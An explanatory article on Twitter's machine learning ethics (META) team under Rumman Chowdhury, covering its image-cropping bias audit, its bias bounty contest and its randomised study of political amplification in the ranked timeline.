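# Twitter's machine learning ethics team (META) under Rumman Chowdhury, 2021–2022

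## The team, its staff and its remit

The Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team was a group of engineers and researchers at Twitter who tested the company's algorithms for harm. It was unrelated to Facebook's parent company, which took the name Meta in October 2021, after the team was already using it. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist with a doctorate in political science, directed the team from February 2021 until November 2022, when Twitter dismissed almost the entire team a week after Elon Musk took over.

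These algorithms were mostly machine learning models, which learn from past examples to make predictions instead of following rules written by a programmer. On a social network, they typically predict how likely a user is to like, share or answer a post. Twitter's main feed, the Home timeline, shows tweets either newest first or in an order that depends on such predictions. In *How Twitter got research right*, a November 2021 article in Platformer, the journalist Casey Newton explained that a ranked feed usually combines several models, sometimes dozens. The system gives their predictions different weights.

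An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the models give tweet A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and tweet B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B ranks higher. If a reply also counts for 1 point, A ranks higher, with 0.11 to B's 0.07. The choice of weights gives one author more readers even though nobody has decided that author deserves them.

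An algorithmic audit is a structured test of whether an automated system treats groups of people differently or harms them. The auditor chooses the groups, defines equal treatment, and compares the system's results for each group. The comparison can reveal a difference but often doesn't explain it. Chowdhury told Platformer that auditing differs in this way from cybersecurity, where investigators who find how an attacker got in can usually work out why the system was vulnerable.

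### From Cortex to Chowdhury

The team existed before Rumman Chowdhury became its director. It was part of Cortex, Twitter's central machine learning organisation. In its job advert for the role, *Director, ML Ethics Transparency and Accountability (META)*, Twitter described META as a working group with an existing mission to make the company's machine learning systems fair, transparent and accountable. Luca Belli, a mathematician by training, was one of the founders, according to Tech Policy Press' *Luca Belli*.

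Ariadna Font Llitjós, an engineer with a doctorate in natural language processing, led Twitter's Machine Learning Platform organisation, which included the META team. Tech Barcelona's *TB Members Calling #92* dates the start of her leadership to more than three years before November 2022, well before Chowdhury came. Her speaker's biography, 4YFN's *Ariadna Font Llitjós*, credits her with making responsible AI a top objective for the whole company and with growing the team. She probably supplied this account herself, as speakers tend to, though it fits the hiring that followed.

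Chowdhury had led responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture since 2017. In November 2020 she left to found Parity AI, a start-up that aimed to close the "translation gap" that slows companies when they audit their own models. Twitter hired her and her team within months. Platformer called this an acquisition of the start-up. Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, a June 2021 interview with Chowdhury, describes the deal more precisely. Twitter "acqui-hired" the team, meaning it made the deal to get the people, and Parity re-incorporated under new leadership.

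Chowdhury joined Twitter as director on 22 February 2021, announcing it on Twitter that day. The Next Web's *Twitter will reveal how its algorithmic biases cause 'unintended harms'* (2021) also gives February, but a Tech Brew interview with her implies two other dates. Tech Brew wrote that the deal came two months after November, which would be January, while Chowdhury said she had been in the role for about three months, which would mean she started in March.

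Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she had not been looking for a job. During the talks she asked to meet people from across the company, from policy and communications to the chief technology officer, and liked what she heard. She made up her mind when Parity's lead investor asked what she wanted to have done in five years. She answered that she wanted to push the young field of responsible AI in the right direction, and few companies had Twitter's reach.

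### Who worked on the team

Twitter gave no headcount when it introduced the team publicly in April 2021. Chowdhury said that June that the team was hiring "pretty aggressively" in both research and engineering, but she did not give a headcount either. The advert for the director's job listed experience managing at least five engineers or researchers as a requirement, which weakly suggests a small team.

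Jutta Williams, who had worked at Google and Facebook, was the product lead. Inverse's *This is how Twitter plans to fix its biased algorithm* gave her title in April 2021 as staff product manager for machine learning ethics, and she still held the post when Newton interviewed her that November. A professional biography, IAPP's *Jutta Williams, AIGP, CIPP/E, CIPP/US*, dates her move to the payments company Bolt to December 2020. That date cannot be right, but December 2021 would fit.

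Belli was research lead, according to Tech Policy Press. Kristian Lum, a professor known for her work on machine learning in criminal justice, joined in 2021 as head of research, according to eMarketer's *As ethical AI teams proliferate, will Big Tech listen?*, which drew on reporting by the news site Protocol. Lum stayed until the dismissals of November 2022, as did Joan Deitchman, whom Gizmodo (2022) identified as the former senior engineering manager. Twitter had advertised for a senior engineering manager to lead researchers and engineers while "balancing fairness considerations with business requirements", a phrase it also used for the director.

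Tomo Lazovich, a physicist, was a senior machine learning researcher on the team and developed ways to measure inequality in outcomes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tomo Lazovich*. Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, Ferenc Huszár and Irene Font Peradejordi also worked on the team's projects.

The team's papers list some co-authors who were not on its staff. Shubhanshu Mishra, who worked on the study of image cropping, belonged to another Twitter team. Moritz Hardt, who worked on the study of political content, was a paid consultant. eMarketer reported that Sarah Roberts, who co-directed a centre for internet research at the University of California, Los Angeles, would join as a consultant.

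### The Responsible Machine Learning initiative

On 14 April 2021 Twitter announced a company-wide programme called Responsible ML, in a blog post by Williams and Chowdhury. It had four pillars:

- taking responsibility for the company's algorithmic decisions
- equity and fairness of outcomes
- transparency about those decisions and how Twitter arrived at them
- agency and algorithmic choice for users

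The META team led a working group drawn from technical, research, product, and trust and safety teams. The META team's role was to assess unintended harms caused by Twitter's algorithms and help the company decide which to address first. Williams and Chowdhury said that systems already in use should still be monitored because a model that handles hundreds of millions of tweets a day can drift, perhaps subtly, from what its designers intended.

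In the post, Twitter promised three analyses within months: a test of the image-cropping model for racial and gender bias, a fairness assessment of Home timeline recommendations across racial groups, and a study of what it recommended to people of different political ideologies in seven countries. It also said it would publish some of its unsuccessful attempts to fix problems, which companies seldom volunteer. It promised much less on algorithmic choice, which would give users more control over what the algorithms show them, and said that work was at an early stage.

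The announcement benefited from coming soon after Google lost both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in public disputes. Critics often accused technology companies of using ethics programmes to deflect regulation. Mitchell, whom Google had fired in February, praised Twitter's approach, The Next Web reported.

### Sorting models by risk

Twitter ran many models for many purposes, and a small team could not investigate them all in depth. Chowdhury's answer was a procedure for deciding where to look, which she described to Tech Brew in June 2021:

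1. The team goes through Twitter's inventory of models and interviews the owners of each, the people inside the company who are responsible for it.
2. The owners answer a series of questions about their model.
3. The answers put the model into a high, medium or low risk class.
4. Members of the META team then work with the owners to test the model for the particular problems that the questionnaire brought up.

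At that point the team was still working through the inventory and pointing out problems as it found them. Chowdhury called it a "building the plane as you fly it" moment. When Tech Brew asked how many models there were and how long the job would take, the published answer gave no figure for either. She said that some process had existed before she arrived, and that she aimed to standardise it and add structure.

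The second step of the procedure has an obvious weakness, because owners can report only the risks they know about. A model with an unnoticed harm may be put in the low class and never reach the fourth step. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that not knowing about a harm does not excuse a company from responsibility for it. The bias bounty, a contest that paid outsiders for showing harms in an algorithm, was one way to find what the owners had missed.

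To spread testing beyond the META team, engineers were also building a "Responsible ML workbench", a set of tools for other Twitter staff to assess their own models. The team was preparing training for machine learning engineers on the available tools. Chowdhury wanted Twitter to find harms before users encountered them. She said the industry was normally firefighting, which she thought took more time in the long run than building proper systems once. She responded to the complaint that such checks stifle innovation by saying that engineers work faster when they know where the limits are.

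Twitter also set out to hire someone to run audits as a permanent practice. It advertised for a *META Red Team Lead* (a red team looks for weaknesses in its own organisation's systems) who would recruit a team, assess models together with their developers, keep a catalogue of the ethical problems they found and write an annual report on model risk. The salary for applicants in Colorado was $217,000 to $304,000 a year. Twitter also advertised what was plainly the same job under the title *META AI Risk and Security Lead*. Both adverts named Chowdhury as director and described the practice as new, so Twitter was still setting up its standing audit group some time after she arrived.

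### What the team could decide

The META team could examine models, publish what it found and argue for changes. Neither the April announcement nor the job adverts gave it the power to block a launch or withdraw a model. Twitter said in the announcement that the team's findings might lead the company to remove an algorithm, but would not always bring visible changes to the product. It expected the director to discuss the trade-offs of product changes with senior leadership, and expected the red team lead to make sure that someone dealt with the harms that audits uncovered. It did not say what would happen if a product team refused.

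Job adverts are weak evidence of whether a team had veto rights, and this team may have had more informal influence than its adverts indicate. But Chowdhury's description also suggests an advisory role. She said she wanted her staff to be "trusted consultants" to the people who owned the models. She also said she would be disappointed in a job that only involved publishing papers, since academics could do that, and that a team inside a company had a duty to change the product. The team had no formal power to do this, so it had to rely on persuasion.

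Chowdhury thought three conditions mattered most for a team like META, drawing on research she published near the end of her time at Accenture. The first was access to leadership, and she said that the META team met some of the most senior people at Twitter very regularly. The second was how a company measures success, both for its staff and for its models. Twitter had already tried to measure the health of conversations on the platform as well as counting users and revenue, and she took that as a sign that she would find allies. The third was how a company reacts to bad news. She pointed to the complaints about image cropping in autumn 2020, before she joined, when senior leaders publicly committed to specific steps and, in her judgement, followed through.

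She was a serving director, four months into the job, when she judged that Twitter met all three conditions, so her favourable assessment is not surprising. The conditions also share a weakness, because each depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the company. In 2021 eMarketer doubted whether ethics teams at large technology companies would have much say in decisions. Newton, who admired the META team's work, was more worried about how long the team would last. He wrote in Platformer that in his experience "teams like this are fragile". Leaders are pleased with the findings and keep hiring, he said, but then budget cuts, personality conflicts or fear of regulators lead to the team being worn down or reorganised out of existence. He wrote in November 2021 that the META team's long-term future was "not assured".

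## Tests of the image-cropping model by the team and by outsiders

The META team's audit of image cropping grew out of complaints from Twitter users in September 2020, before Chowdhury joined. Twitter automatically cropped large photos for timeline previews. Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted a picture of a Zoom call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview cut the colleague out and showed only Madland, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*.

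Other users started running their own tests. The programmer Tony Arcieri posted collages containing Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, with the faces in different positions. The preview showed McConnell every time, even when Arcieri changed the colour of the men's ties. Obama appeared only when Arcieri inverted the picture's colours, Höppner (2020) reported in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* for the German broadcaster DW. But when DW tried two other pairs, the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger and the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, the preview showed the Black man both times. The researcher Vinay Prabhu posted 92 pictures made from standardised portraits, and the previews showed the Black face in 52 of them (Gizmodo Australia), which is close enough to half that it could be due to chance.

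Twitter responded on 1 October 2020 with a blog post, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. It had tested the model before launch, with 200 trials for each of four pairs of groups, and had found no racial or gender bias. A test of 200 trials has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so it would usually miss a preference of 54% to 46%. Twitter conceded that it should have published the method when it ran the tests and should have foreseen the potential for harm. It promised to do a more rigorous analysis and to rely less on automatic cropping whatever the analysis found.

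### How the model chose a crop

Twitter had introduced the cropping model in 2018 to make photos a more consistent size and fit more tweets on the screen. It was a saliency model, meaning one that predicts which point of a picture people will look at first. Twitter trained it on public collections of eye-tracking data, which record where people's eyes go when researchers show them pictures. Cropping took three steps:

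1. The software laid a grid of points over the picture, and the model gave each point a saliency score.
2. The software took the single point with the highest score.
3. It trimmed either the height or the width to get the shape the device needed, keeping that point inside the crop and near the centre where possible.

The one exception was that the software kept the middle of the picture if the scores on the left and right halves were almost the same.

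When two people were far apart in a tall picture, the preview could show only one of them. For example, if a picture is 600 pixels wide and 3,000 tall and the preview is 600 by 336, almost nine-tenths of the height has to be cut. If the highest score falls on a face at the top, the preview leaves out a face at the bottom, even one that scored nearly as high.

### The audit of May 2021

In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested whether the users' examples were part of a pattern by running the model on pairs of faces. They built a set of celebrity photos called WikiCeleb from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and used the gender and ethnic group recorded there. They compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men, two groups at a time. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the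 two side by side, ran the model and noted which photo contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing.

Their fairness test was demographic parity: when two people compete for the crop, each group should win about equally often. The model fails the test for group a, compared with group b, if

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here R = 1 means the highest-scoring point falls on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is how much inequality the tester will tolerate. The numerator is the share of contests that group a wins, and the denominator is the share that group b wins.

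White women won 63.5% of their contests with Black men, the widest gap the audit found. Black men won the other 36.5%, for a ratio of 36.5 / 63.5, or about 0.57. The model fails because, with a tolerance of 0.2, any ratio of 0.8 or less counts as a failure.

Twitter published the main results in a blog post, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). It reported an "8% difference from demographic parity" in favour of women and a 4% difference in favour of white people. Each figure is a distance from 50%, but is easy to misread as the gap between the two groups, which is twice as large. The table converts the figures into shares and ratios.

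| Comparison | Share of contests won | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women against men | 58% to 42% | 0.72 |
| White people against Black people | 54% to 46% | 0.85 |
| White women against Black women | 57% to 43% | 0.75 |
| White men against Black men | 52% to 48% | 0.92 |

With the same tolerance (ε = 0.2), the model would fail on gender but pass on race overall, so the choice of ε matters a lot. Yee and colleagues used statistical significance to interpret the gaps. With 10,000 trials, the margin of error was about 1 percentage point, so they treated any share above 51% as a real preference within this set of photos.

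The audit confirmed that the model favored white people over Black people, though much less strongly than Arcieri's collages had suggested. It also found that the model favored women over men, the opposite of what some users had complained about. The researchers used artificially joined photos of celebrities, mostly from the United States and other Western countries, so the percentages don't measure how often the model cut someone out of a photo that a user had posted.

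### Where the gaps came from

Yee and colleagues repeated the test with every photo scaled to the same height, and the results barely changed. They also tried scoring each photo separately and then comparing the two highest scores. Women still scored higher than men more often than not, but white women's advantage over Black women shrank, and Black men now scored higher than white men more often than the reverse. The racial gap therefore depended partly on what else was in the picture.

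Yee and colleagues tentatively suggested contrast as an explanation. Most WikiCeleb photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and dark eyes stand out more on light skin. Prabhu's 2020 portraits had plain white backgrounds, and the model's small preference there had been for Black faces. Contrast might also explain the preference for women, whose faces vary more in brightness, perhaps partly because of make-up. The researchers called these observations speculative and said that contrast would not excuse the disparity. They had not examined whether the eye-tracking data was biased.

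Yee and colleagues were more confident about the effect of always taking the top score, which they called argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. Suppose two people in a photo score 0.51 and 0.49. If 1,000 users post the photo, all 1,000 previews show the first person. If the software instead chose at random in proportion to the scores, about 510 previews would show the first person and 490 the second. A tiny difference in score therefore determines who appears in the preview, and the effect grows when popular accounts share the photo. They left measuring this amplification to a later study.

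Choosing the crop at random would reduce the problem, but the same photo could get a different crop each time, and the crop would sometimes land on something unimportant.

### Why the audit recommended removing the model

Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting the model for demographic parity, so that every group won half its contests, would not be enough. They saw the main risk as representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out rather than from denying it money, work or services. They gave the example of a photo of two people, one with darker skin and one with lighter skin. Cropping to the darker-skinned person means something different if the two are software engineers than if they are criminals, but demographic parity counts both crops the same way.

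The researchers also objected to the assumption that every picture has a best crop that eye-tracking data can predict. A person posting a photo may want viewers to notice something else, and automatic cropping took that decision away. This argument would hold even if the measured gaps were zero. It is weaker where the pictures are less sensitive or the audience is smaller, and they accepted that automatic cropping might be suitable there.

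The researchers compared several replacements. Users could choose among a few points the model scored highly or mark the focal point themselves, which gives them more control but more work. Showing the whole picture needs no model, though very long or wide pictures become too small to read. They recommended removing saliency-based cropping and studying the alternatives with users, especially those from marginalised groups.

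In March 2021 Twitter began testing full display of photos with standard proportions on its iPhone and Android apps. In May it gave the feature to everyone, together with an accurate preview for the person writing the tweet. Twitter concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". It had promised a similar change in October 2020 and was already testing it two months before the audit came out, so public complaints probably deserve much of the credit. In August 2021 the website still relied on the cropping model, so a Twitter spokesperson called the removal "a work in progress" in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*.

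### Crops that missed the head

Users had also posted examples in which the preview showed a woman's chest or legs and left out her head. They suspected that the model had learned a "male gaze", a term from film theory for the depiction of women as objects for heterosexual men to look at. Yee and colleagues tested this on 100 WikiCeleb photos of women and 100 of men. To make crops more likely to land on the body, they chose photos that were at least 1.25 times as tall as they were wide and had more than one high-scoring region. At most 3 crops per gender missed the head, and for both men and women these landed on things like the number on a sports shirt. A smaller check on photos showing more bare skin gave similar results.

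*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a later study by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane presented in 2022, found the problem to be common. They collected 336 photos of women at red-carpet events from Walt Disney Television's public albums. Each photo had to meet the same minimum proportions as in the Twitter audit and show the woman's full body in front of a backdrop covered in logos. Twitter's model produced a crop resembling the male gaze in 138 of them, or 41%. The rate ranged from 19% for the 2016 Emmy awards to 79% for that year's ESPYs, an American sports awards ceremony.

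The choice of photos, but not chance, can explain the difference between 3% and 41%. Both groups of researchers found that the model could give lettering and logos higher scores than faces. A typical celebrity photo has little lettering, and if it shows only the head and shoulders, a crop can hardly miss the head. On a red carpet, logos surround the whole body, and a crop centred on one at waist height shows the waist. Some crops looked fine only because the highest-scoring logo happened to be beside the woman's head. The Twitter audit gives an idea of how often the fault occurred across a broad set of celebrity photos, while Prabhu and colleagues measured its frequency in the kind of photo that had prompted the complaints.

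Their study had no photos of men, so it can't show that the model treated women worse than men in the same setting. Given the mechanism, the model would probably have cropped photos of men in much the same way. But Yee and colleagues had already argued that such a crop can harm women whatever its cause, since viewers see only the result and women have a long history of being reduced to their bodies. The fault was also avoidable. On the same 336 photos, Google's cropping tool failed to include the whole face only three times, and crops based on Apple's saliency model always included it.

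Prabhu and colleagues also tested race and gender, using studio portraits of equal size from the collection Prabhu had used in 2020. They placed one face at each end of a tall picture with a white block between them, copying the layout of Arcieri's collage. The model selected white women over Black men in 448 of 500 pairings, or 90%, compared with 63.5% in Twitter's audit. It selected white men over Black men in 294 of 500, even though the surroundings were white. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model selected light skin because it stood out against dark backgrounds.

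The researchers warned against relying on any of these percentages. They found that changing a picture's proportions, lighting or background could change which group the model favoured, so testers could get the result they wanted by choosing the right set-up. This probably explains why the informal tests of September 2020 disagreed so much. The META team's figures also depend on the set-up.

### The bias bounty

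Yee told Tech Brew that the team's audit was "pretty limited in scope", since it had reduced race to Black and white and there could be many other problems. In summer 2021 the META team invited outsiders to look for such problems through its bias bounty, modelled on the rewards companies pay to people who report security flaws. Twitter described the contest as the first in the industry.

Chowdhury got the idea three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Twitter's chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, approved it, and Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, endorsed it in a tweet after meeting Chowdhury and Williams. The team then had about four weeks to prepare. Williams had to settle matters with the legal, security and marketing staff, and found that mentioning Agrawal's support helped. The cropping code was already public, which eased worries about trade secrets.

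The scoring rubric was the hardest part of the contest to design, because people disagree more about what counts as a harm than about what counts as a security flaw. The team listed types of harm, including stereotyping, under-representation, and psychological and economic harm. It gave points for severity, likelihood and the number of users affected, with more for entries that explained the social context or showed harm to more than one marginalised group. Twitter opened the contest on 30 July to anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs security bounties, and closed it on 6 August (Twitter, 2021).

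Eight entries had arrived when Williams went to bed on the last night, and by morning there were four times as many. The team had less than 48 hours to grade them before passing them to four judges: Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation, Patrick Hall of the law firm Bnh.ai, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security. The prizes came to $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*. First place earned $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500, and the most innovative and most generalisable entries earned $1,000 each.

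### What the entrants found

Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. He used an image-generating model to create realistic faces, then altered features such as skin tone, apparent age and face shape while keeping the rest of the face as similar as he could. He checked whether each change raised the face's highest saliency score. Comparing each face with an altered version of itself avoided a difficulty in the META team's audit, where two celebrities might differ in pose, lighting and background as well as race.

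Kulynych raised scores in 37% of cases by making skin lighter, warmer or more contrasting, in a quarter by making the face more stereotypically feminine, and in 18% by making it younger, according to ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms*. Slimming the face also had an effect in 18% of cases. The method is imperfect because an image generator can't change one feature with complete precision, and the coder had to judge whether a face looked more feminine. Kulynych also measured scores rather than whether faces were cropped out, although a small rise in score is enough to decide the crop when the software always takes the highest.

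The other winners looked at quite different things. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) described several of the entries:

- HALT AI, in second place, found that the model sometimes cropped out people with grey hair, people with dark skin and wheelchair users.
- Roya Pakzad, in third place, compared memes in English and Arabic and found that the model favoured Latin script.
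- Vincenzo di Cicco found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin tones.

Another prizewinner showed that adding padding around a picture could get round the cropping, according to ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age language and skin tone issues*. Collier (2021) reported for NBC News, in *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*, that researchers also found the model tended to ignore people wearing headscarves. The META team's audit had already found that the model favoured white people over Black people, but it could not have shown a bias against older people, wheelchair users or people in headscarves, because its photos were labelled only for race and gender.

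### Objections to the contest

The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that studies harm from automated systems, praised much of the rubric but objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock, its director of research and design, told Tech Brew that small groups often suffer the worst harms. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the scoring would discourage entrants from working on problems that affect trans people. The team and judges noticed that the rubric was not rewarding findings they valued, and created honourable mentions for some of those entries on the spot.

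Speed was another limitation. Kulynych put his entry together in a week and told ZDNet that working so quickly could produce false positives. He still thought it was worth the risk, because early warnings are useful even without rigorous proof, and academics without access to a company's code can take months or years to show a harm. He recommended giving future entrants more time.

The contest also posed little risk to the product, since Twitter had already removed the model from much of its service. Twitter told ZDNet that it had not held the contest to identify further changes to the product. Yee and Font Peradejordi hoped the findings would help other companies, because the biases seemed to come largely from publicly available eye-tracking data. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a study by Kenway, François and colleagues for the Algorithmic Justice League, cautioned that bounties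 work only if an organisation can assess the reports and act on them.

Kulynych told ZDNet that looking for bias in a system takes for granted that the system should exist, and that a company could use a bias bounty to make a harmful system look legitimate. A facial recognition system that worked equally well for everyone, for example, could still invade people's privacy.

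## The randomised experiment on political content in the timeline

The META team's study of political content used records of what millions of people saw on Twitter, whereas the cropping audit had used test pictures. The records came from an experiment Twitter had been running on its users since 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) used them to check a complaint from politicians on all sides that Twitter's algorithms boosted their opponents. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the audience of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party.

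The researchers had the idea in November 2019, long before Chowdhury arrived. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, received their paper on 11 December 2020, months before Twitter promised a seven-country study in April 2021. Twitter released the results that October, and the journal published them in December. In the published version, Huszár and colleagues listed META as their Twitter affiliation and thanked Chowdhury, among others, for feedback and support.

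### How the experiment worked

When Twitter began ranking the Home timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts on the newest-first version, as a baseline for monitoring and improving the ranking. The researchers compared this control group with a treatment group, a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline like everyone else. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have started out with similar interests and politics. A consistent difference in what they saw would therefore be evidence of the ranking's effect.

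Sources give two very different sizes for the control group. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* gives 11,617,373 users, while the paper's summary gives nearly 2 million. The larger figure counts every account in the group on 5 June 2020, including dormant accounts and bots, while the smaller counts only accounts active on a given day. The smaller figure probably comes from Twitter's report of 186 million daily users that spring, 1% of which is 1.86 million. Huszár and colleagues reported that about 12% of the accounts in the experiment logged in on a single day, which would make the daily figure for the control group about 1.4 million.

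The researchers found 3,634 accounts belonging to members of the national legislatures of Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose countries with at least 100,000 accounts in the control group and reliable lists of politicians' accounts. They left out Turkey, which had enough users, because they could find accounts for only 110 of its 600 legislators. They studied the politicians' own tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020, including replies and retweets with a comment, and counted only views from the politician's own country.

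Ranking still had some effect on users in the control group. If the ranked timeline shows someone a politician's tweet that they would otherwise have missed, and they retweet it, a follower in the control group may see it too. This makes the two groups more alike, so Huszár and colleagues expected their figures to understate the effect of ranking. That seems right for any one party, but the measured gap between left and right could be too large or too small, because one side's tweets may spread to the control group more than the other's. Control users also received algorithmic recommendations elsewhere on Twitter, such as trends and suggested accounts.

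Twitter had also changed the ranking system since 2016, partly in response to differences between these two groups, so the results describe the system as it was in mid-2020.

### Reach and the amplification ratio

The reach of a set of tweets is the number of users who encounter at least one of them in a given period, in this case a day. The researchers counted an encounter when at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for at least half a second. The amplification ratio compares reach in the two groups:

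amplification ratio = (reach in treatment group / (4 × reach in control group) − 1) × 100%

The 4 corrects for the treatment group being four times as large as the control group. The published formula also adds 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction, which avoids dividing by zero but makes almost no difference when the numbers are large.

Suppose 5,000 users in the control group see a party's tweets on one day. If ranking made no difference, 20,000 users in the treatment group would see them, and the ratio would be 0%. If 30,000 see them, the ratio is 50%. If only 15,000 see them, the ratio is −25%, which means ranking has shrunk the party's audience.

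Reach measures how many people see a party's tweets, so a user who sees one counts the same as a user who sees forty. The ratio therefore can't show whether ranking shows a party's existing readers more of its tweets.

### Which parties gained most

The largest gaps between left and right were in Canada, where the ratio was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. If the two parties in each country had equal audiences on the newest-first timeline, the Canadian Conservatives would reach 87% more people than the Liberals on the ranked timeline (2.67 / 1.43), and the British Conservatives 30% more than Labour (2.76 / 2.12).

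The right also gained significantly more in the United States, Japan, France and Spain. In Germany the difference between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats could have been due to chance.

Ranking increased the reach of left-wing parties too, and some parties had ratios above 200%. One likely reason is that the ranked timeline could also show tweets that accounts the user followed had liked, while the newest-first timeline showed only those accounts' own tweets and retweets.

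Being in government did not explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. Excluding ministers and leading opposition figures in those two countries from the analysis made little difference. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and AfD in Germany, La France Insoumise and Rassemblement National in France, and Vox in Spain, generally had lower ratios than moderate parties in the same country.

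### Parties and individual politicians

The researchers found no significant link between individual politicians' amplification ratios and their party. Ranking raised some politicians' reach by up to 400% and reduced the reach of others. With so much variation, a modest difference between parties would be hard to detect. But the party and individual results can both be correct, because a party's reach counts each reader only once.

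In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each, and the treatment and control groups are the same size for simplicity. On the newest-first timeline, each politician reaches 100 people, with no overlap, so each party reaches 200. Ranking brings every politician 100 new readers, so all four have an individual ratio of 100%.

In the first party, both politicians gain the same 100 people. The party now reaches 300 people, so its ratio is 50%. In the second party, the politicians gain different people, so the party reaches 400 and its ratio is 100%. Ranking gives every politician the same boost but helps the second party twice as much.

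Huszár and colleagues gave overlapping audiences as a possible explanation but did not report how much the audiences overlapped. A few very active politicians can also dominate a party's figure, so the researchers recalculated it many times with random selections of each party's members. Their main result concerns each party's combined audience, so it does not mean that a typical Conservative member of parliament got a bigger boost than a typical Labour one.

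### The findings on news outlets

The researchers also studied tweets, from any user, that linked to political news articles from US outlets. They sorted the outlets by political leaning using ratings from two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The AllSides set alone covered about 100 million tweets and 6.3 million articles.

With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones. It amplified the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left, which had an amplification ratio of 12%. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had a relatively low ratio of 10.5%. The other groups differed little, although ranking amplified neutral outlets significantly less than other groups.

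AllSides and Ad Fontes largely agree about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes tends to put left-leaning outlets closer to the centre. For example, AllSides rates the New York Times's news coverage as leaning left, while Ad Fontes rates it as neutral. Moving such a large newspaper between groups can change the figures for both. The effect of ranking also varied widely within groups. AllSides put both Vox and BuzzFeed on the left, but ranking increased Vox's reach by 16% and reduced BuzzFeed's by 2%. The news results are therefore much weaker evidence of a tilt to the right than the results for parties.

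The Conversation reported that outlets on the far left and far right were not significantly amplified compared with moderate ones, which is similar to the finding for political parties. The researchers thought that strong partisan bias in news might be associated with higher amplification.

### Why the right may have gained more

The experiment links the gap to ranking but does not identify its cause. The ranking models based their predictions on factors such as a tweet's topic and the user's past interactions with its author. Chowdhury and Williams told Platformer that right-wing politicians might tweet in ways that attract more comments, which would push their tweets up the ranking. Williams said the weights might be part of the cause, but that Twitter had not intended political affiliation to have an effect, a claim the experiment cannot test.

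Twitter gave a similar warning when it released the study, saying it had identified what was happening but that finding out why was much harder. It said that all algorithms amplify something, so amplification is not a problem by default. It becomes a problem when the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. Twitter said it needed to find the root cause before deciding what changes, if any, to make.

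The effects of users' behaviour and Twitter's design choices are hard to separate. Twitter decides how much a predicted reply counts when it ranks tweets, so if one party's tweets attract more replies, its larger audience is due both to the users who reply and to the weight Twitter gives replies. Even if the team had found the cause, it would still have had to decide whether to correct for it. Chowdhury told Platformer that nobody wanted the company to engage in "social engineering of people's voices", though she also wanted to avoid unfair political bias.

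Later evidence supports part of the explanation based on user behaviour. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the newest tweets. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. But the study measured how partisan a tweet was regardless of its side, so this result doesn't explain why the right gained more than the left.

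### The plan for outside replication

Outside checks mattered because Twitter had employed or paid all six authors, and its public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams had to approve the paper. According to Huszár and colleagues, they alone chose their hypotheses and methods, and the reviewers asked for no changes. Other Twitter staff had influenced the work earlier, probably for the better. The researchers added five countries after the public policy team objected to an initial focus on the United States and United Kingdom. They added the second set of ratings because of doubts about relying on AllSides alone.

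Twitter offered other researchers aggregated data on request, including each party's ratios and the daily audiences of news outlets. They could use it to redraw the main charts but not to check how the study's team had calculated those figures from users' records. Twitter conceded in a 2022 post, *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, that the data it could safely share had limited attempts to replicate the study.

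Its proposed solution was a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for studying data without seeing it. The company keeps its data on its own server and gives outside researchers mock data with the same structure. The researchers use the mock data to write their analysis code, then submit it. If the company approves the code, it runs on the real data and the researchers receive only the results, which the software can slightly alter to protect individual users.

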